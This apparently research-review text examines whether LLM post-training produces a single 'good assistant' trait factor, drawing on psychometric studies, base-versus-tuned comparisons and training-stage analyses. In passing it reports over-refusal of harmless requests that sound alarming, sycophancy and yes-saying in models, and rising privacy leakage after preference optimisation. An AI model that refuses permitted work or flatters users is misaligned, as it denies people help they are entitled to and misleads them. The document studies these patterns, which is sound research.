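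Developers seem to agree on what an assistant should be like. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested nine models from nine developers. In each trial, they offered a model two traits from a list of 144 and told it to adopt one without naming it. A model with little or no assistant training then guessed which trait the answer showed. Krishna and colleagues used these guesses to rank each model's traits by Elo score, the kind of score used to rank chess players. The models' rankings correlated at 0.763 on average. Traits such as "structured" and "precise" were near the top for most models, and "sycophantic" was in the bottom 15 for every model. The models differed most on stylistic traits, such as "poetic" and "playful".

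These results concern trait levels and scatter, and provide little evidence about correlations between desirable traits. Elo scores have the same limitation as the forced-choice counts discussed earlier, because no model can score high on everything. Krishna and colleagues suggest that developers converge because they have similar text, raters and safety requirements, but did not test these causes.

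### A "good assistant" factor in self-descriptions

The questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* produced the broad "good assistant" factor mentioned earlier. Juan Manuel Contreras wrote its 300 items about language model behaviors, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to all 25 models 30 times. The factor analysis kept 100 of the 240 direct questions, and 29 of these belong to the good-assistant factor, which he named Responsiveness. A high score describes a model that adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages with the request.

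Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, had correlations of at most 0.09 in absolute value with the other four factors. Models that describe themselves as engaged and adaptable are therefore no more likely to describe themselves as cautious. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the questionnaire's 12 original dimensions, but it is much narrower than a factor uniting helpfulness, honesty, agreeableness and harmlessness would be.

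The number of factors was partly a judgement. Parallel analysis supported 19, but Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation. The same five factors appeared in separate halves of the data and in most analyses that left out one developer's models, but the five-factor model fit the data poorly overall.

He then compared what the models said about themselves with what they did. Each model answered 20 ordinary prompts five times, giving 2,500 answers. Three LLM judges rated the answers, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

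| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but neither agreed much with the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Noise in the ratings does not explain the gap for Guardedness, because people rated that factor more consistently than any other.

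Responsiveness is therefore a stable tendency in how models describe themselves, but there is little evidence that it describes how they act. Its correlation with human ratings is 0.18, and correcting for noise raises the estimate only to 0.26. The confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so a moderate link is still possible.

The correlation with LLM judges was higher, at 0.53. The difference from 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this was a single test without correction for the other comparisons. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation with the judges to 0.67. Post-training may teach models a common idea of a good assistant, which shapes both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. If so, agreement between LLM self-reports and LLM judges is weak evidence that a trait is real.

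This is also a reason for caution about Petrova and Burden's judge, although they measured behaviour and had people check some of the scores. They found agreement of 0.84 across individual conversations chosen to include clear passes and clear failures. Contreras measured agreement across whole models, where the differences are smaller, and found 0.51.

### Several factors in the behaviour of agents

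In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for factors in what agents do during real tasks. They collected 345,667 public records of agents at work and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. Some features described the agent's actions, such as how often planning follows analysis, and others described its choice of words. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran the agent, they kept 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

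They found two factors in the actions, which they named planful and deliberate, and four in the language: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. However, they analysed the two sets of features separately, so no factor could span both. They also used varimax rotation, which redistributes the variance among uncorrelated factors so that each feature loads mainly on one. This can divide a dominant factor into two of similar size.

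The published loadings show that this happened with the action features. The eigenvalues of ΛᵀΛ, where Λ is the table of loadings, give the sizes of the factors before rotation. Rotation changed the two action factors from about 70 and 8 per cent of the variance to 43 and 35 per cent. Before rotation, the pattern looks much like Petrova and Burden's. The dominant factor comes partly from the choice of features, because many of the 31 action features count planning and analysis in different ways. The language features have no dominant factor. Before rotation, their two largest factors each explain a little over a quarter of the variance.

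The action factors also depend on uncertain labels. An LLM labeled each step as planning, analysis or another activity, and Zhao and colleagues compared its labels with a person's on 56 steps. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for analysis.

The result provides little evidence about a good-assistant factor, because few of the features are good or bad in themselves. An agent scores high on "responsible" for using words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", and this factor correlated at −0.31 with success on tasks. It also correlated at −0.68 with release date, so newer models write this way less. Planfulness was the only factor that correlated positively with success, at 0.38.

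### The choice of traits

The number of factors depends heavily on which traits a researcher measures. Suppose traits fall into two unrelated groups, and traits in the same group correlate at 0.54. For the same models, the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance with eight traits from one group, 46 per cent with six from one group and two from the other, and 33 per cent with four from each.

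Narrow sets of traits tend to give one factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals of many kinds of harmful request within one benchmark, MultiJail, and found that a single factor dominated. Models that refuse one kind of harmful request therefore tend to refuse others, but the benchmark does not test whether they are also honest or helpful.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight benchmarks covering refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (declining harmless ones) and truthfulness. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated at 0.65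 with contextual harm.

The labels may fit the three factors less well than they seem to, because some of the separation could come from how the benchmarks were scored. All four benchmarks behind refusal strictness used LLM judges. The two behind truthfulness used smaller trained scoring models, although one of them, Do-Not-Answer, measures refusal. The two behind contextual harm searched the answers for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also note that they cannot tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

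Models that scored higher on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a test of answering harmless requests that look alarming, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. All three tests used the same scoring method, so differences between types of scorer cannot explain this conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models showed the same trade-off when trained on harmlessness alone.

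Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours include neither over-refusal nor a separate measure of ordinary helpfulness. Several of them are closely related. Avoiding deception, for example, correlated above 0.92 with avoiding strategic deception, resisting manipulation and resisting boundary erosion, in which a user escalates requests step by step. The benchmark therefore measures similar kinds of good conduct repeatedly and omits the behaviours most likely to conflict with them. Giving the same 24 models harmless requests that sound alarming would be a harder test of the general factor than adding another measure of deception.

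## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Petrova and Burden had no base-model scores to compare with those of their 24 assistants. Testing a base model alongside the assistant trained from it provides those scores, and any difference between the two can come only from post-training or from a change in how researchers questioned them. Three groups of researchers have made such comparisons with questionnaires, so their results concern how models describe themselves.

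### Six pairs and the Big Five

*The Personality Illusion* covers six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It answered every item 27 times, once for each combination of three system prompts, three levels of output randomness and three runs.

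On average, the instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable, better at self-regulation and less neurotic than their base models. The researchers tested these differences with a logistic regression that predicts whether a model is base or instruction-tuned from its six trait scores. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism, while extraversion and conscientiousness had no clear effect. The openness coefficient means that one more standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that a model is instruction-tuned by e^1.48 ≈ 4.4, if the other five scores stay the same. The paper misinterprets it as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations in openness.

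Scatter fell significantly on every trait except agreeableness, but the size of the fall is less certain. The introduction gives 40.0 per cent for the Big Five and 45.1 per cent for self-regulation, whereas a figure caption gives 60 to 66 per cent and specifies the median absolute deviation. These may be different statistics. The test compares all the answers from base models with all the answers from instruction-tuned ones, so a fall could mean that the assistants resemble one another more, or only that each assistant gives more consistent answers.

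For the correlations, the researchers regressed self-regulation on the Big Five, separately for base and instruction-tuned models.

| Trait | Coefficient in base models | Coefficient in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | not significant | 15.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Extraversion | not significant | 23.33 |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Neuroticism | not significant | −16.27 |

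After instruction tuning, the desirable end of each of the five traits predicted greater self-regulation. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to showing a good-assistant factor that appears with post-training, and the paper concludes that training strengthens the correlations between traits.

The regression is an indirect way to show that, because it relates self-regulation to the Big Five but doesn't measure how the Big Five relate to one another. Self-regulation could depend on all five even if they were unrelated, just as an exam total depends on every question even if the questions have nothing in common. The coefficients are also slopes, which depend on how widely the scores vary as well as on how closely they correlate. (The paper calls the self-regulation scores standardised, but a coefficient of 23 can't be in standard deviations, so the scores are probably in raw questionnaire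 points.) With a single predictor, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the outcome's standard deviation to the predictor's. If the percentages in the introduction apply to standard deviations, that ratio changed by a factor of 0.549 / 0.600 = 0.92, which would have lowered the slopes slightly. Unequal shrinkage is therefore an unlikely reason for the rise. Noise in the base models' answers is a more likely one, since it flattens slopes.

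The effective sample is also small, because each side's 162 completed questionnaires (6 × 27) come from only six models. A regression with five slopes and an intercept fits any six model averages exactly. The remaining information comes from differences between prompts and runs within a model, so the result mixes two units of analysis. As described, this regression has no term identifying the model that produced each row, although the logistic regression does. The researchers also worded the questionnaire prompt differently for the two kinds of model.

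The paper's variance inflation factors also limit how far the traits can have merged. A trait's factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other traits predict. All six factors were below 2, so the other five traits predicted less than half of each trait's variance. This limit still allows fairly high correlations. If all six traits correlated equally at r, R² would be 5r² / (1 + 4r), which reaches one half at r = 0.57. Six traits that all correlated at 0.54, the average among Petrova and Burden's behaviours, would therefore still have factors below 2. The factors were also calculated on base and instruction-tuned models pooled together, so they don't show how far the traits merged in the instruction-tuned models alone.

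### When a prompt pushes one trait

If post-training had merged the traits into one factor, changing one trait should change the others. *The Personality Illusion* tested this on twelve instruction-tuned models, the six small ones and six larger ones that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had no consistent effect on self-regulation. A prompt describing a self-controlled character was associated with higher conscientiousness and, according to the paper, reduced agreeableness and openness.

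The reduction may not be real, because the researchers again used a regression that predicts the condition from all six scores at once. In such a regression, a trait can have a negative coefficient even though its average rose. Suppose self-regulation and agreeableness correlate at 0.6, and the prompt raises the first by one standard deviation and the second by 0.3. The coefficients are then 1.28 and −0.47. Agreeableness gets a negative coefficient because it rose by less than the 0.6 standard deviations expected from its correlation with self-regulation. The result is still evidence against a complete merger, in which the traits would rise in step, but a partial merger remains possible.

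The prompts had little effect outside the questionnaires. The agreeable character did not make models consistently more likely to give in to a user's opinion on a moral dilemma, and the self-controlled character did not reliably change how many cards they turned over in a gambling task. Across the twelve models, about 24 per cent of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Only 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, and chance would give 50 per cent.

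### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked beyond the Big Five by giving 50 finished assistants 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, thinking style and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models, the second for 12.0 per cent and the third for 6.8 per cent.

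A component that size could be a good-assistant factor in self-description, depending on what its ends represent. Human raters judged the content of 289 items. Models at one end agreed more with items about inner life, such as bodily sensations and feelings, and less with socially desirable items. In a regression on six rated properties, social desirability had a larger weight (−0.41) than inner life (0.23), and all six together explained 22.1 per cent of the differences between items. Models at the other end therefore disclaim feelings and present themselves well. Models from the same developer could have very different scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of any model, −10.34. The highest was 8.05.

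The 47.1 per cent figure is for questionnaire summaries. When part of the same team reanalysed the 1,308 separate items, the first component explained 19.2 per cent and the second 8.4 per cent. Some of that drop comes from noise, because when the same models answered the same item twice, their answers correlated at only about 0.53. Some also comes from keeping one score per questionnaire, which discards whatever doesn't fit that questionnaire's main dimension.

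The reanalysis also revealed a second dimension. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, randomly split the models in half, repeated the analysis on each half, and found that two components recurred but the third did not. Rotating the two gave one dimension of distress, lack of control and admitted flaws ("I tend to be lazy") and another of warmth, absorption and meaning ("Even little things can make me happy"). They wrote 24 items for each dimension and tested them on 41 of the original models. Scores for the same dimension correlated at 0.84 across three differently worded versions, while scores for different dimensions correlated at 0.27.

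Assistants with low scores on the distress scale report much less distress for themselves than they attribute to a typical person. Among the 41 assistants, the quarter with the lowest scores had an average agreement with distress items of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, when answering as themselves, but 0.47 when simulating a typical person. For the quarter with the highest scores, the two figures were 0.54 and 0.58.

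### Sixty-seven pairs

None of the 50 models was a base model, so the 48 items were then given to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations, including 82 base models. This produced 67 usable pairs, each a base model and a version post-trained from that checkpoint. Another 11 pairs were excluded because the post-trained model, often a small one specialised in code or mathematics, gave too few valid answers.

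Warm and meaningful self-description rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average rose in every organisation. The shift was large compared with the spread, as the tenth percentile among post-trained models (0.56) almost equalled the ninetieth among base models (0.58). The gap between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles also narrowed, from 0.30 in base models to 0.19 in post-trained models. The six smaller pairs also showed higher levels and less spread after post-training.

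Claims of distress and flaws rose by only 0.04 on average, but individual models moved much more, in both directions. Llama 3 70B fell from 0.58 to 0.41 on distress while its warmth rose from 0.44 to 0.79, as a good-assistant account would predict. Llama 4 Scout rose on both, from 0.24 to 0.44 on distress and from 0.23 to 0.69 on warmth. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 0.47 to 0.08 on distress while its warmth hardly changed. Model size explains part of this variation. Among base models, distress scores were unrelated to the number of parameters (r = 0.11), but among post-trained models, larger ones claimed less distress (r = −0.42). Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers set stricter limits on what their most capable models may say about themselves. They had not predicted this interaction before the analysis, but it held up in many checks.

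Yes-saying also changed, which the small average rise does not show. After post-training, agreement rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on every group of distress items and by 0.22 on the reverse-worded items, which describe calm and restraint. Greater agreement with both kinds of item indicates yes-saying, but the reverse-worded items are flipped in scoring, so agreeing with them lowers the total. Yes-saying may also account for some of the rise in warmth. Across the pairs, the gain in warmth correlated at 0.51 with the change in a yes-saying index built from contradictory statements such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed".

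### Did the two dimensions separate?

Among base models, distress and warmth scores correlated at 0.52, and a factor analysis put both on a single general factor. Among post-trained models, the correlation was 0.30, and the two dimensions formed separate factors. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that post-training separates dimensions that are combined in base models.

A good-assistant factor would make models that claim more warmth claim less distress, so the correlation between the two should be negative. In base models, by contrast, those that score high on the single factor answer yes both to being overwhelmed and to having found a purpose. Post-training weakened that factor, and the averages don't show a good-assistant factor replacing it. But the fall in the correlation from 0.52 to 0.30 also brings it closer to the negative value that a good-assistant factor would produce, so the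 fall alone is not evidence against one.

Noise can't have created the correlation between distress and warmth in base models, because noise lowers correlations. In base models, reliability, estimated with Cronbach's alpha, was 0.62 for distress and 0.69 for warmth, and correcting for it raises their correlation from 0.52 to about 0.80. Reliability was higher in post-trained models, where the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.30 to about 0.36. By this estimate, cleaner measurement would make the drop in correlation after post-training look larger.

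Yes-saying is a much better candidate. When Plisiecki and colleagues held their yes-saying index constant, the correlation fell to 0.26 in base models and 0.06 in post-trained ones. The index rests on only four answers, so it captures yes-saying imperfectly and leaves some of it behind. How much can be worked out roughly. If the index correlates equally at q with both scales, holding it constant turns a correlation r into

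(r − q²) / (1 − q²).

For 0.52 to become 0.26, q² must be 0.35. Noise in the index lowers q², and dividing by the index's reliability corrects for this. If the reliability were 0.68, the true q² would be 0.35 / 0.68 = 0.52, and yes-saying would account for the whole correlation in base models. For post-trained models, a reliability of 0.85 would be low enough. The actual reliability may well be lower than either figure. Across all the models in this sample, answers to a repeated item correlated at 0.25 for one item and 0.49 for another. Four answers with correlations in that range would have a combined reliability between 0.57 and 0.79.

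Some of the base models' yes-saying may also come from the way they were tested. Base models can't follow a chat format, and when a pilot used one, only about 5 per cent of a base model's answers were usable. The researchers therefore gave base models a plain prompt and restricted their output to the numbers on the answer scale, whereas most post-trained models answered in their usual chat format. Under that restriction, a base model with a mild bias towards high numbers would agree with everything.

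The difference between 0.52 and 0.30 is uncertain. If all 82 base and 101 post-trained models were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Models from the same family are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The dimensions did not separate in every group of post-trained models. Among the 69 models that Plisiecki and colleagues ran themselves in chat format, distress and warmth correlated at 0.13. Among the 32 that they reached through a hosted service, the correlation was 0.63, higher than in base models, and the scales were very reliable. They attribute this to the hosted models being large frontier releases, although their tables list several with about 3 or 4 billion parameters. The hosted models differ mainly in whether they claim any inner life, pleasant or unpleasant, which is close to the single dimension that Plisiecki and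 colleagues found in the 50 finished assistants.

### Measuring each trait twice

Another design varies the prompts given to a single model. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They presented every item in 1,250 ways, combining 50 short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. Each combination is one observation, so the correlations are across personas and prompts.

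Giving a model two questionnaires that measure the same traits can test whether it keeps those traits distinct. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across the two tests (convergent validity), and scores for different traits should correlate less (discriminant validity). Serapio-García and colleagues report the average correlation for the same trait and how far it exceeds the average for different traits, ignoring signs. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the average correlation between different traits, shown below for the six pairs of equal-sized models.

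| Pair | Same trait, base | Different traits, base | Same trait, tuned | Different traits, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The correlation between different traits rose in every pair, mostly from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the table can't show whether the traits were more or less distinct before tuning. The base models' scores for the same trait on different tests also failed to correlate, so their answers carried almost no information about any trait. If a model's extraversion score on one test doesn't predict its extraversion score on another, neither score can show whether extraversion is related to agreeableness.

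Strangely, base PaLM's scores for different traits correlated at 0.29, while its scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.05. Unreliable answers can still correlate if something unrelated to personality influences them, and the wording of the answer scale is a plausible cause.

For the tuned models, the two columns do measure how distinct the traits are. If both tests measure the same five traits and differ only in noise, the noise shrinks both correlations by the same factor, so their ratio estimates the true correlation between different traits. The ratio is 0.53 for the tuned PaLM, 0.75 for the smallest Llama 2 and 0.50 for Mixtral. In the human sample discussed at the start, Big Five scales correlated at no more than 0.27 in either direction, before correcting for noise. So the traits are probably less distinct in tuned models playing personas than in people.

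The blurring also shrinks as models grow. The ratio is 0.67 for tuned PaLM with 8 billion parameters, 0.53 with 62 billion and 0.43 with 540 billion. Serapio-García and colleagues found a similar trend in a factor analysis, which they present very cautiously. In their two strongest models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72 per cent of the items fell on the expected trait, compared with under 45 per cent in the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in Mixtral. This analysis could not have revealed a general factor, because they set the number of factors to five in advance and kept the factors uncorrelated.

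Google trained the tuned PaLM models on example answers to a wide range of instructions, without preference comparisons. The correlation between different traits was 0.46 in the 62-billion-parameter version, about the same as the 0.43 in Llama 2 Chat 70B, which was trained with RLHF. This suggests that traits can blur together this much without a preference signal.

### Why the results point in different directions

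Two of these comparisons appear to show traits becoming more correlated after post-training, and the third shows them becoming less correlated. Differences in the reliability of the base models' scores explain much of the disagreement. Serapio-García and colleagues' base models gave answers with almost no trait information, so the traits of any coherent assistant would look more correlated by comparison. Plisiecki and colleagues' base models gave noisy but usable answers, and the correlation fell after post-training. *The Personality Illusion* reports little about how consistent its base models' answers were across items, so cleaner scores could also explain some of the rise in coherence it found.

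The choice of traits also matters, because a single change in the models could raise some correlations and lower others. Suppose post-training makes models differ more in how flatteringly they describe themselves. Openness and agreeableness would become more correlated, because flattery raises both scores. The correlation between warmth and distress would fall, because flattery raises warmth scores and lowers distress scores. In the earlier example of yes-saying, a shared variance of 0.5 made any two independent scales correlate at 0.33. If flattery adds a variance of 0.3, two desirable traits correlate at (0.5 + 0.3) / 1.8 = 0.44, while warmth and distress correlate at (0.5 − 0.3) / 1.8 = 0.11. A researcher who measured the first pair would report that the traits had merged, while one who measured the second would report that they had separated.

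Nobody has shown that this happened in these models, but the account predicts that both patterns should appear in the same pairs. Giving the Big Five questionnaire to the 67 pairs would be an easy way to test this.

Plisiecki and colleagues correlate scores across models, so they measure whether assistants that describe themselves as warm also admit to flaws. Serapio-García and colleagues instead correlate scores across personas within a model, which shows how traits go together in the characters the model plays. A model can learn that kind people tend to be diligent without becoming more diligent itself when it becomes kinder.

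None of these four papers tests the merger claim directly, because none compares full correlation matrices of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour for the same models before and after post-training. Such a study would need about 135 before-and-after pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in one correlation from 0.2 to 0.5. With 67 pairs, the correlation would have to rise to about 0.6 for the same chance of detection. Base models would also have to attempt the same tasks as the assistants, perhaps with a few example conversations in the prompt, and raters would have to score both without knowing which was which.

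## Finding which training stage changes the correlations

Comparing the base and assistant models in each pair cannot identify which kind of post-training changed the correlations, because the two models differ in every kind at once. Identifying it requires saved copies, or checkpoints, of one model before post-training and after each stage, including SFT, DPO and any later reinforcement learning. The research institute Ai2 releases such checkpoints for its open OLMo and Tülu models.

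### Four checkpoints of one model

The researcher asks every checkpoint the same questions, scores the same traits, and computes the correlations for each checkpoint separately. If the preference signal merges traits, the correlations should jump between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. If they jump between the base model and SFT, imitating an assistant's answers is enough to merge them.

The prompt wording also has to stay the same. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on identical plain-text prompts without the chat format, so only the weights differ. Each prompt contains one person's real answers to a questionnaire, and the model answers six other questionnaires as that person. Doing this for 272 people yields a 16-by-16 table of correlations between traits for each model. The same procedure would work on SFT and DPO checkpoints.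 An assistant may behave unusually without its chat format, so it would be worth testing the post-trained checkpoints with and without it.

The study must compute the correlations across personas or prompts within each checkpoint, because one lineage has only four models. Suppose average honesty scores are 2, 4, 5 and 5 at the four checkpoints, and average agreeableness scores are 3, 5, 7 and 8. These averages correlate at 0.96, but only because both rose during training.

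Reliability also changes from stage to stage, which can make the jump in correlation appear at the wrong stage. The invented figures below show the correlation between two equally reliable traits.

| Checkpoint | Observed correlation | Reliability of each trait | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| After SFT | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| After DPO | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
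| After reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The observed correlation rises most during SFT, when the model learns to answer questions cleanly, but after correction for noise, three quarters of the rise occurs during DPO.

Even a real jump at DPO could come from the texts in the preference data rather than the preferences. Rerunning DPO with altered data can separate the two explanations. According to Ai2, outside researchers can reproduce the whole Olmo pipeline, change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints. The interpretability company Goodfire took this approach with the DPO stage to study a harmful behaviour that emerged there in OLMo 2. Its researchers used data-attribution methods to rank the training pairs, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers. They repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint and compared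 the results with a run on the unmodified data. A researcher could test for a merger by rerunning DPO with all the preference labels shuffled at random, which keeps the texts and the training method but removes the information about which answer was preferred.

### Five kinds of trustworthiness

Li and colleagues used part of this design in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, but they measured average scores rather than correlations. They trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They first used SFT to train each model to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO and PPO separately, each starting from the SFT checkpoint.

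| Dimension | Change at SFT | Change at PPO or DPO | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | Most of the worsening | Smaller change | Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 |
| Recognising immoral acts | Better | Better again | Missed cases fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Truthfulness | Most of the worsening | Smaller change | Accuracy fell by 25% |
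| Privacy | Little change | Most of the worsening | Leaks rose by 12% |

The five dimensions did not move together at either stage. SFT made the models better at recognising immoral acts but more biased and less truthful. Preference optimisation improved moral recognition further and reduced toxicity a little, but made the models leak more private information. In the privacy test, the user lists some phone numbers, says they are private and then asks for one. Giving the number is helpful but breaches privacy, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here again.

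A greater tendency to answer "yes" could explain two of the largest changes. On the bias test, "yes" means agreeing with a stereotype. On the ethics test, it means judging an act to be wrong, which is always correct because all 983 acts are wrong. Assuming the models gave only yes or no answers, their rate of "yes" rose from about 43 to about 60 per cent on the ethics test and more than doubled on the bias test. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to sycophancy. The same tendency to agree would make the models look more ethical, and adding harmless acts to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement is real.

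The stages also narrowed the models' output. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's own text, which is lower when the text is more predictable. Averaged over the four models, perplexity fell from 6.70 to 6.29 after SFT and then to about 6.1 after PPO or DPO. SFT therefore accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the fall in this experiment, before any preference optimisation.

### What SFT inherits

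Other researchers have also found that much of the change happens during SFT. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When Llama 3 3B was trained with SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and the shift was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

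Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and describe the further changes as minimal. This understates the effect of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a frozen reference model. It raised support by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate action. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine combinations of three algorithms and three topics, so preference optimisation did shift answers in the same direction.

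Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally weak effect to the data. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same positions, so the comparisons contain little information about which positions are preferred. When they built pairs with a wide gap in values, preference optimisation did change the models' positions, and the outcome depended on the algorithm. In the earlier formula, a trait gets almost no weight in the reward if it hardly differs between the two answers in each pair.

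Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went through the full training process, with versions given only SFT after pretraining. Scores were very similar on tests that included alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team limits the claim to Gemini. It shows no scores for the pretrained models alone, so the similarity could come partly from pretraining. One reader also suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning may simply be weak.

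A change at SFT could still come from preferences, because SFT data can contain them indirectly. Li and colleagues' SFT data contained only answers that had won a comparison. The chatbot in WildChat was GPT-3.5, which had gone through preference training, and Bhatia and colleagues think its neutral answers explain the neutrality of the models trained on them. A clean test of SFT would need example answers that people wrote and that were not selected by preference.

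### Changing the mixture and the order

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled both the training data and the training stages. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The training methods were SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards each relative to the others.

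Every model began with SFT. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so that differences in the final scores came from the last stage's data.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. For example, a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers would side with Democrats on more than 70 per cent of the questions where it sided with either group. Paths ending in GRPO amplified the imbalance less than those ending in SFT or DPO. The order of the stages therefore mattered, with SFT, DPO and then GRPO giving the weakest amplification and GRPO followed by DPO giving strong amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

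Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training could undo an existing political leaning. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama, ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic in their answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. When they used both DPO and GRPO, some versions did not return to the middle with any mixture.

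The theory of preference optimisation predicts this result for DPO. Let q₀ be the probability that the model gives one group's answer before DPO, q the probability afterwards, and p the share of comparisons that favour that answer. At the optimum,

logit(q) = logit(q₀) + logit(p)/β, where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

If the comparisons are balanced, p is 0.5 and logit(p) is zero, so q equals q₀. With β = 0.5, a model that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.5 only if 25 per cent of the comparisons favour its existing answer, and a model that starts at 0.99 reaches it only if 9 per cent do. The formula also predicts amplification, because a neutral model (q₀ = 0.5) trained with p = 0.7 ends at 0.84. It does not explain why SFT also produced amplification, since the model that best fits a 70 per cent mixture gives the majority answer 70 per cent of the time.

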